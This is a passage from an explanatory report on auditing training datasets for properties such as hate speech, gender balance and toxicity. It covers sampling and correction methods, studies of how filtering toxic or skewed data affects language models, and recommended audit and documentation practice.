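Labelling a random sample is the simplest way to estimate prevalence. Suppose people label 2,000 random texts and find 14 hateful ones. The estimate is 0.7%, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.007 × 0.993/2,000), or 0.37 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.33% to 1.07%. With so few hateful texts, an interval designed for small counts is more reliable. Wilson's, for example, runs from 0.42% to 1.17%.

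The next table shows how many randomly sampled texts people would have to label for the margin of error to be a quarter of the prevalence, for example 0.7% plus or minus 0.175 percentage points.

| Prevalence | Labels needed | Expected number with the property |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 250 | 50 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 60 |
| 0.7% | 8,700 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 | 61 |

How precisely a sample measures the prevalence of a rare property depends mainly on how many examples of it the sample contains, and about 60 are enough for this margin. Even the 20,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled from Kenya contained only 31 hateful ones, so the margin on the estimated prevalence is about 35% of the estimate. Perspective's average precision there was 9.1%, with a margin of 6.1 points.

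Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, advise against estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data unless people label some of the new texts. If the property is fairly common in a single dataset, they recommend having people label a random sample and using the proportion with the property as the estimate. If the property is rare, they recommend using the classifier to choose which texts people label.

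### Sampling by score band

To do this, the auditor divides the texts into bands by score, has people label a random sample from each band, and scales each result up to the size of its band. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, because people supply all the labels. Here is an invented example with 100,000 texts and 2,000 labels.

| Score band | Texts | Labelled | Hateful in sample | Estimated hateful in band |
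|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 44 | 220 |
| Next 9% | 9,000 | 600 | 22 | 330 |
| Lowest 90% | 90,000 | 1,200 | 2 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 68 | 700 |

The estimate is 700 hateful texts, or 0.7%, with a margin of 0.25 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 4,100 labels to reach the same margin. The scaling is essential because the unscaled share, 68 out of 2,000, is 3.4%, almost five times the estimate.

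The lowest band is worth labeling even though 1,200 labels turn up only two hateful texts there, because it holds an estimated 150 of the 700. Real classifiers also give lower scores to a similar share of hateful texts. Tonneau and colleagues found that the highest-scoring 10% of tweets contained between 70% and 90% of the hateful ones in most of their samples, but only 40% in Turkish.

The lowest band also causes about two thirds of the uncertainty, since each hateful text found there stands for 75. If the band contains 150 hateful texts, the sample has about a one-in-seven chance of including none. The formula would then treat the band as having no hateful texts and give 0.55% plus or minus 0.15 points, an interval that just excludes the true value. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage on one dataset of rare events, meaning that its intervals missed the true value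 much more often than they should have. It concludes that rare events remain difficult for model-guided labelling when there are few labels.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the labels between bands, assigns more labels to bands that are large and contain a mixture of positive and negative texts. The auditor must guess how mixed each band is before anyone labels it. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), the rule may not help much if those guesses are poor, or if the bands are about equally mixed. On one image dataset, the rule assigned too few labels to the highest-scoring band, which turned out to be quite mixed.

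Pinterest uses a version without bands. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small minimum ensures that every item can be chosen. The estimate gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen. Compared with sampling by views alone, this method increased the share of rule-breaking items in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the method also made the interval 46% narrower. But when they used the fourth power of the risk score, to concentrate more on risky items, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

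### Combining labels with the tool's output

An auditor who has labelled a random sample can also use the tool's output for all the other texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the tool's average over the whole dataset and subtract its average error in the labelled sample:

Estimate = average of the tool's output − average of (tool's output − human label)

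Both the output and the label are 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not. With n labelled texts and N unlabelled ones, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (output − label)/n + variance of output/N)

The margin is small when the tool is usually right, because the output and the label then rarely differ.

Suppose a tool labels 39% of 100,000 stories as having a male main character. People then check 500 random stories and find that 200 have a male main character. The tool missed 20 of these and wrongly labelled 15 others male, so its figure for the sample is one point too low. Adding that point to the tool's 39% gives a corrected estimate of 40%, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would also give 40%, but with a margin of 4.3 points, and reducing that to 2.3 points would take about 1,700 labels.

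The same method does badly on the hate-speech example. Suppose the tool flags 2.41% of all the texts, and that in a random sample of 2,000 it misses 5 of the 14 hateful texts and wrongly flags 40 others. It then overcounts by 35 texts in the sample, or 1.75 points. Subtracting this from 2.41% gives a corrected estimate of 0.66%, with a margin of 0.66 points, so the interval starts at zero. The labels alone gave 0.7% with a margin of only 0.37 points, because the tool's false alarms add more random variation than its correct flags remove.

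*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the tool's output by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the tool. In the hate-speech example, the best weight is about 0.17, and the margin is 0.35 points, only slightly smaller than without the tool.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the tool's output explains. R² is about 0.73 for the stories but only 0.10 for the hate speech. A tool with few false alarms would save more labels, but an auditor would need labels to check how often the tool raises false alarms.

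The next table compares the methods for a prevalence of 0.7%, 2,000 labels and the same tool.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from a random sample | 1.1 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.66 |
| Random sample, without the tool | 0.37 |
| PPI++ | 0.35 |
| Sampling by score band | 0.25 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap when it used language models to judge which of two models gave better answers. The win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, and the Rogan-Gladen intervals for it had widths of 0.76 to 0.96. They always contained the true value, but only because they covered most of the possible range. PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide and still contained the true value as often as they should.

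### Using old labels on new data

All these methods need labels from the dataset being audited. An auditor with many similar datasets may want to label one and reuse the results for the rest, but this requires assuming that some properties are the same across them all.

Wu and Resnick did this for comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, chosen mostly by Neyman allocation, and used Perspective to estimate toxicity for every week of 2022. Adding up Perspective's scores as if they were probabilities gave estimates that were far too high on all three platforms.

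They corrected the scores in two ways. The first assumes that comments with a given score are as likely to be toxic as they were in 2021. The second assumes that toxic and non-toxic comments each have the same distribution of scores as they did then. The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on a version of the second assumption, because it treats recall and the false-positive rate as fixed.

The choice of assumption mattered more than the number of labels. In late 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and less toxic under the second. Perspective's scores dropped when Jigsaw changed the model in May 2022. Estimates based on the second assumption fell sharply, but those based on the first changed only slightly. The comments probably didn't become less toxic that week, so Wu and Resnick consider the first assumption more suitable for toxicity.

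The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate. In one simulation with a true prevalence of 60%, the wrong assumption gave an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. Wu and Resnick suggest finding out which assumption holds by labelling a second sample from one of the new datasets, or by repeating the analysis with a different classifier and choosing the assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree.

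## Do these figures predict how a model will behave?

With enough human labels, an auditor can accurately estimate how much of a dataset is hateful or how many of its characters are men. People usually want such figures because they expect the data to affect a language model. Ghosh and Srivastava, for example, warn that systems might do better on ePiC's stories about men than on its stories about women. They report their own models' accuracy only for all the test stories together, so the warning is untested.

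It also combines two claims, because ePiC is used for both training and testing. In the main task, models trained on 1,500 of the stories and then had to name the proverb for each of the other 1,000. A male majority might affect what a model learns if it is in the training stories, but in the test stories it can affect only the model's score.

### A skewed test set

Suppose the 1,000 test stories have the same mix as the whole dataset, with 480 mostly about men, 260 mostly about women and 260 balanced. Suppose also that a model names the right proverb for 32% of the first group, 22% of the second and 27% of the third. Its overall accuracy is 28.1%. If the test instead had 370 stories mostly about men, 370 mostly about women and 260 balanced, the model's accuracy would be 27.0%.

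The male majority raises the total score by about one point. Whether or not the test is balanced, the ten-point gap between genders shows up only when each gender is scored separately. Balancing the test would only reduce the 95% margin of error on that gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. A test set's gender share is therefore weak evidence of whether its scores are fair.

Even a real gap might have a cause other than gender bias. For example, the stories about women might illustrate harder proverbs. An evaluator could check this by swapping the genders in every story and seeing whether the model's answers change.

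### Swapping pronouns during training

To find out how a feature of the training data affects a model, researchers need to change that feature and keep everything else the same. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did this for pronouns in *Pythia* (2023). Pythia is a family of language models trained on public text in a known order, with copies saved at 154 points during training. The researchers took saved copies of four models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and repeated the last 7% of their training on the same text, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

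They then tested the models on a version of WinoBias, measuring how often a model gave the more stereotyped pronoun a higher probability. This happened less often in every retrained model, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. The models' general language ability changed little.

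Because only the pronouns differed, the result shows that the gender of pronouns in training data affects stereotyping. It doesn't show how much a modest skew matters, because the researchers replaced masculine pronouns throughout rather than, for example, moving a share from 61% to 50%. A model's bias also may not be proportional to the skew. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to have more extreme social biases than their training data. They also could not tell whether fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores reflected real changes in the models or an unreliable test.

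The swap also changed two things that an audit would measure separately. Turning "he" into "she" raises the share of feminine pronouns and puts "she" next to words like "mechanic". The second change may matter more for stereotypes. In the example of 500 stories about male surgeons and 500 about female nurses, swapping the genders would leave the gender share at 50% but reverse every association between gender and occupation. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) used this principle to build two training sets from Wikipedia sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical, that were identical apart from the swapped terms.

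### From pretraining to a particular task

Ghosh and Srivastava took models such as RoBERTa, which had already learned from a large amount of text (pretraining), and trained them further on 1,500 stories from ePiC (fine-tuning). If such a model handled female characters badly, the cause could lie in either stage.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether biases from pretraining carry over into fine-tuned models. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data was more promising. But pretraining still mattered, since they found that changing only how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective when a model was already pretrained.

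*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more encouraging results for early corrections. The researchers first trained a model to be less biased on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned it on another task without further correction. They tested this approach on hate-speech detection, toxicity detection, coreference resolution and guessing people's occupations from short biographies, and concluded that it was effective. The two studies are compatible if only some corrections survive fine-tuning.

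Making ePiC's stories half male and half female might therefore change a model's behavior very little. To test the warning directly, someone could fine-tune one copy of a model on the original stories and another on a balanced version, then give both the same test stories with male and with female characters.

### What filtering does to toxic output

Researchers have tested the effects of toxic training data more often, usually by removing it. Comparing existing models also suggests a link between toxic data and toxic output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4.3% of the documents used to train the language model GPT-2 had a Perspective score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.6% in C4. An earlier test, reported in the RealToxicityPrompts paper, found that when GPT-2 wrote 25 passages without a prompt, there was a 33% chance that at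 least one was toxic. For Welbl and colleagues' own model, trained on C4, the figure was 16%. The two models differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation. The difference in output was also much smaller than the difference in data, about twofold compared with sevenfold.

Welbl and colleagues then trained the same type of model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on versions of C4 without the documents above a given Perspective score. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

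| Documents removed | Documents left | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering by toxicity score reduces toxic output. Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic, so the improvement was not just an artefact of Perspective.

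However, the usual audit figure, the number of documents scoring 0.5 or more, would not have predicted these results. It would have been zero for all three filtered versions, yet the models trained on them differed considerably. The strictest filter removed 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so most of the text it removed was text that few auditors would call toxic.

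### The cost of filtering

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) mainly asked what else a model loses when text is left out of its training data. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. The table shows their results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on all of it. They fine-tuned each model before testing it on toxicity detection and question answering.

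| Documents removed | Data left | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but slightly worse at recognising it. At every threshold, toxic generation fell by a much larger percentage than recognition did. Longpre and colleagues note that question answering may have suffered simply because there was less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved question answering.

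The percentages removed are not comparable with those in the previous table. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that still contained pages with words from a list of obscenities, and Welbl and colleagues used a version without those pages. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data from the first version, but only 0.6% of documents in the second scored 0.5 or higher.

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for quality, keeping documents that resembled Wikipedia and books. Documents the quality classifier rated high were about as toxic as those it rated low, so an auditor measuring toxicity would have had little reason to expect the filter to affect toxic output. But toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. When they removed the highest-quality documents instead, it rose by 10%.

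Some of this increase may be noise, because training is too expensive to repeat many times. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of results for unfiltered C4, with a measure of toxic output at 3.9 in the first and 3.4 in the second. Using the first set as the baseline would reduce the largest increase from 11% to about 6%.

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data partly so that the model would be useful for tasks such as hate-speech classification. The results on toxicity detection support this reason, though they suggest that moderate filtering does little harm to detection. Meta also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data.

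### Who bears the cost

Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity filtering affected some groups more than others. They measured each model's loss, the average surprisal per token, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Before filtering, the loss was almost identical for Wikipedia sentences about male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414). Filtering raised it for both, but more for female actors. The toxicity filter therefore produced the kind of gender gap that Ghosh and Srivastava expected from an unequal gender share.

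Filtering also increased the loss more for tweets in African-American English (AAE) than for tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the AAE tweets, 5.53 compared with 4.77. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in AAE, and Perspective tends to score the dialect as toxic, so a filter based on it will probably remove some of those documents.

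Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they tried to make GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. They fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments or used a second model to steer its output, rather than filtering its original training data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on tweets in African American English (AAE) and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Before any intervention, perplexity was about three times as high for AAE. With one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

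Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's and found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in AAE. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments that all these methods use, in which AAE and mentions of minorities are disproportionately labelled toxic.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. This can change the effect of toxic pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the data.

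They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. Another was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows average toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100.

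| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, as an auditor would expect. But after any of the treatments, the model with 4chan data was less toxic than the one without it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with few toxic examples doesn't represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so toxicity is hard to suppress without damaging something else. In support, they found that simple classifiers could identify toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model with 4chan data.

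Some of the 4chan model's advantage disappears when the models are compared at a similar loss on ordinary text. Strong steering increased this loss more in the 4chan model than in the C4 model. Medium steering of the 4chan model led to about the same loss as strong steering of the C4 model (2.85 compared with 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again at higher percentages.

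Li and colleagues tested only one small model and one source of toxic text, which is too little to support their claim to have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data. All the toxicity experiments here used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and developers now use far larger models with much more training after pretraining. The results still show that the same audit figure can predict more toxicity in an untreated model and less in a treated one.

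### Reading level

These experiments provide no comparable evidence about readability. Longpre and colleagues calculated a Flesch-Kincaid grade for every document, but they varied the data by age, toxicity, quality and source, not by reading level. A simple comparison between sources would not isolate the effect of readability, because sources also differ in other ways. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, books were the most readable category but also the longest and most toxic. Removing them reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Any of these properties, or the subject matter, could have caused either change. An average reading ease of 66.5 is therefore not evidence that a model trained on ePiC would write simply or learn easily.

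### When the same classifier filters and grades

Most of the toxicity results above use Perspective both to choose the training data and to score the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides the classifier's errors. In an invented dataset of 10,000 documents, for example, the classifier catches most open abuse but misses most politely worded prejudice, and it wrongly flags some harmless documents that name a minority group.

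| Type of document | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open abuse | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Polite prejudice | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Harmless, names a group | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Other harmless text | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 380 | 9,620 |

Filtering reduces the true share of toxic documents from 5% to 2.3%. But if an auditor runs the same classifier on the filtered dataset with the same threshold, it will flag nothing, because the filter has already removed every document above that threshold. The audit will miss the 220 toxic documents that remain, nearly all of them politely worded prejudice, and it won't show that the filter also removed a fifth of the harmless documents about minorities.

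A model trained on the filtered data may then write less about minorities and still produce polite prejudice. Both would tend to give it a good score from the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues describe a further step in the loop, in which researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective. They reviewed how researchers used the tool but did not measure how much the loop distorts results.

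The experiments differ in how far they avoid the problem. Li and colleagues chose their toxic text by its source and used Perspective only for grading. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both for filtering and for grading toxic output, but they tested toxicity detection on separate datasets. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because they would also use it to grade the models. When they filtered a model's output, they used a different classifier to avoid this overlap. But they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, so it may share some of Perspective's faults.

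Their human ratings provide the best check on the loop. After strong filtering, most of the passages that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's passages that scored above 0.5. Perspective also rated at least one of this model's continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity after either kind of prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores were 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error.

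## How should an audit be run and reported?

Welbl and colleagues had people read passages from their filtered model that scored high for toxicity, and found that most were harmless. Many dataset audits don't include this kind of check, and the standard formats for documenting datasets do little to encourage it.

### What the documentation formats ask

Gebru and colleagues proposed a datasheet in which dataset creators report whether a dataset contains offensive, insulting or threatening material, and if so, why. Creators also report whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how these are distributed. If they inferred any of the data, such as by using a model to guess people's ages, they should explain whether and how they validated it.

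That last question is about how the dataset's creators acquired the data. Researchers who run a gender pipeline over finished stories just to report a percentage could reasonably skip it. Gebru and colleagues also write that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity. They oppose automating the process of writing one because they want creators to reflect on their choices as they answer.

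Data cards, such as the one Google released with its Open Images collection, are a lighter version of the datasheet. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, pay more attention to the people behind the data, such as the native language or socioeconomic status of those who label it. Ghosh and Srivastava give similar background on ePiC's 166 writers, who they say were probably disproportionately white, college-educated and young, but they base this on a 2016 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, not on information about the writers themselves. Background about annotators helps readers interpret toxicity labels, but it doesn't show how often a classifier is wrong.

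Creators can also answer a datasheet's questions without measuring anything. *DataComp-LM* (2024) presents a huge collection of web text for training language models. In the datasheet, its creators write that the raw collection very probably contains upsetting material and that it is unclear how to divide raw web text into subpopulations. These answers are honest, but they wouldn't help someone compare the collection with another.

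Many creators publish no documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no dataset card. In a sample of 321 cards, only 12% gave information about the annotators. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found all five recommended sections in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. These surveys measure completeness, and a complete card can still contain an unchecked figure. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) relied mainly on reading documentation by hand, because the repositories' structured metadata matched the recommended fields very poorly.

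### What the EU template requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The rule took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

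For text, a company chooses one of three size ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It describes the types of content and the languages, and lists its main sources. It has to describe the demographic characteristics of the training data as a whole only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. If it collected web pages itself, it must also describe their geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. It describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The company doesn't have to report a measured gender share, reading level or toxicity rate, or the error rate of any tool, in any of these entries.

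The European Commission can fine companies that fail to comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the rule applies to model providers, not to researchers who release a dataset like ePiC. A company that trained on ePiC would not usually have to name it either, since the template requires names only for public datasets that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type.

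### A procedure for an audit

An auditor who wants a figure others can rely on has to do more than these formats require. The following steps are listed in order.

1. Write down the question and define the construct before running any software. The definition determines what counts as an error, such as whether a tool is right to flag an insult that one fictional character shouts at another.
2. Choose the unit to count, such as mentions, characters, lines or whole documents. The result can change with the unit even if every count is correct, as it did in the *taz* audit.
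3. Fix the version of the tool and archive it, along with its settings, its threshold or prompt, and its output for each text. Without this record, nobody can tell a change in the data from a change in the software.
4. Draw a validation sample from the audited dataset and have people label it without seeing the tool's output. Error rates from other data may not apply, and people who see the tool's answer may be inclined to agree with it.
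5. Report errors separately for each subgroup that matters to the conclusion. A good average can hide a weak category, as it did with the "feminine" labels in the study of talking animals.
6. Use the human labels to correct the estimate. A larger dataset does nothing to reduce a tool's systematic errors.
7. Give an interval for the corrected figure. It shows readers whether the figure rests on three examples of the property or on sixty.
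8. Name the comparison, and run the same tool on it where possible. A share of 61% is high or low only in relation to something else.

### Toxicity on GitHub

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) followed many of these steps in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. They studied how often discussions of bugs and proposed changes turn toxic on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Their definition of toxicity covers language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, and it distinguishes attacks on people from harsh criticism of code. They counted whole conversations, using 124,757 from 340 projects between January 2024 and January 2025.

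Ministral, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, gave each conversation a toxicity label and eight scores for features such as rising tension, subtle criticism and signs of agreement. A second program, the validator, used the scores to predict which labels were likely to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues had trained the validator on 898 conversations with human labels. When they tested it on conversations held back from training, it caught 69% of the model's mistakes, and 68% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Simpler methods caught far fewer mistakes, with 14% identified from the model's stated confidence and 5% from disagreement with another language model.

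The validator flagged 1,874 of the 124,757 conversations, or 1.5%. Two of the researchers reviewed these in about 16 person-hours and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic, which raised the toxic share from 0.65% to 0.76%. The measured link between conversation length and toxicity also became 2.5 times as strong, because the toxic conversations that the model had missed tended to be long.

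To look for remaining errors, Rahman and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations that the validator had not flagged. Of the 4,800 labeled non-toxic, four were toxic, and of the 200 labeled toxic, seven were not. They estimate that 129 errors remain among the unflagged conversations, which gives an overall accuracy of 99.90%.

Toxic conversations are so rare that labelling every conversation non-toxic would also be more than 99% accurate. Recall is more informative and can be estimated from the same check. Four misses in 4,800 imply about 100 missed toxic conversations in the whole collection, with a 95% interval from about 30 to 260. The final labels therefore include about 90% of the toxic conversations, with a range of 78% to 97%, and the true toxic share is probably closer to 0.82% than to 0.76%.

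The reviewers saw the model's label and explanation for each flagged conversation, which may have influenced them. The study covered only popular projects with signs of moderation, such as a code of conduct, so the result doesn't describe GitHub as a whole.

A comparison with ToxiShield, a toxicity detector built for software discussions, is less convincing. On the 5,000 checked conversations, ToxiShield had an F1 of 0.148 for toxic ones, compared with 0.972 for the automated part of the researchers' method. But the test strongly favoured their method, because it used only conversations that the validator had not flagged, meaning those where it predicted that the model's labels were right.

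### Findings as queries

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used a language model to search for problems rather than to label every text. They audited the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages in more than a thousand languages. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 could query a database of information about the documents and read up to 300 of them. It had to express each finding as a query that selects the affected documents, so anyone can run the query again and get the same count.

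The agent produced seven different findings in three runs. The largest was a set of machine-generated pages that had passed the collection's filters, all on two domains of one free hosting service. The query selected 1,408,437 documents, which made up 5.32% of the total and, because they were longer than average, 12.3% of the words.

A native speaker then labelled documents from each finding, mixed with random documents from the whole collection, without knowing where any came from. A document counted as defective if it was junk or not properly in Slovak. The labels supported six of the seven findings, with defect rates from 53% to 100%, compared with 8% for the random documents. The seventh, a supposed network of machine-translated pages, had a defect rate of 7%, so Šuppa and colleagues released its query marked as unconfirmed.

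A query gives an exact count of the documents it selects, but some of them may be fine. The speaker judged 14 of 19 documents from the hosting service defective (74%, with an interval from 51% to 88%). The service supplies 5.32% of the collection, so its defective documents make up about 3.9% of the collection, with an interval from 2.7% to 4.7%.

Each run cost less than $3, whereas Šuppa and colleagues estimate that having the same model classify every document would cost at least $12,000. All the released tests together take only 0.7 seconds to run on the full collection, because they use information that others had already computed for every document, such as its language and number of profanities.

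One person did all the labelling and labelled only 12 to 21 documents per finding. Without a second labeller, there is no measure of how far two people would agree. The labels also show only how many of the selected documents were defective, not how many defective documents the queries missed.

A simpler method found more problems than the agent did. When the researchers gave the same model 300 documents whose language the software identified with the least confidence, it proposed four queries that the labels supported, at a cost of $1.03. The best agent runs produced three. But the agent also measured how many documents each query selected, which the researchers had to do themselves for the other queries.

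Auditors could report toxicity in the same way, for example by publishing a query for all documents in which at least a tenth of the lines score above 0.9, along with human labels for a random sample of those documents.

### What shared tools should provide

An auditor can't archive a tool that its owner keeps private or check labels whose origin nobody documented. Hartmann and colleagues therefore set ten requirements for the tools that researchers share.

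| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Recording the model, data and metric behind every result, with a version that others can cite |
| Validity | Stating what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accepting information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages, and reporting when it is missing |
| Uncertainty | Making the score reflect how far people agree |
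| Multilinguality | Testing each language and reporting its results separately |
| Independence | Keeping the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Opening the model, training data and labelling instructions to outside auditors |
| Legitimacy | Defining toxicity with the communities affected and preserving their disagreements |
| Accountability | Auditing continuously and publishing the findings and the fixes |
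| Sustainability | Having enough funders that the tool survives if one withdraws |

They count seven of the ten as applying to any measuring tool, which would include coreference pipelines and readability software. Contextuality is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter for any construct that people disagree about. They judge that no existing toxicity classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity.

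Some requirements are already normal practice elsewhere. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, each test has a version number that goes up whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones. Other requirements are harder to meet. For example, a tool that takes the speaker and target into account needs more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues have not built a tool that meets the requirements or estimated what one would cost.

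One archive preserves 5.9 million Perspective scores, with identifiers and details of the queries, but not the texts. Researchers have to get those from the 77 original datasets, and some of the social media posts may no longer be available. Researchers who have used Perspective in their own work can still save its scores, with the date and threshold, until it closes at the end of December 2026.

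### What a small team can do in a day

The GitHub reviewers read about 117 conversations an hour. At that pace, three people could split ePiC's 2,500 short narratives and record whether each one was hateful in about seven hours each. This would eliminate sampling error and the need for a classifier, although the readers could still disagree. Recording the main character's gender at the same time would take somewhat longer.

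For a dataset too large to read in full, two people working for a day could label about 1,900 random texts. If 5% of them had the property being audited, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. For a much rarer property, sampling by score band would be better.

Some useful checks need no labelling. In an hour or two, one person could count the pronouns in ePiC, find the median reading ease, read the ten narratives with the lowest scores and publish the software's output for every narrative. These checks would probably have explained the score of −41.5.

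An uncorrected figure is still worth publishing if the report presents it as the output of a named tool and the tool's errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. ePiC's 61% is a good example, because the pipeline's errors would have to be very lopsided to produce that figure from an even split. An uncorrected rate for something as rare as hate speech is seldom worth publishing, because false alarms can account for most of it.

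### Rewriting the ePiC audit

Ghosh and Srivastava could have made their audit much clearer without new research. In the versions below, square brackets mark details missing from their paper. Some of these may be found in their published code or by rerunning the tools, but measuring error rates would require people to label some of the narratives.

The original sentence on gender states that 61% of the mentions are male and 39% are female. A more careful version would be:

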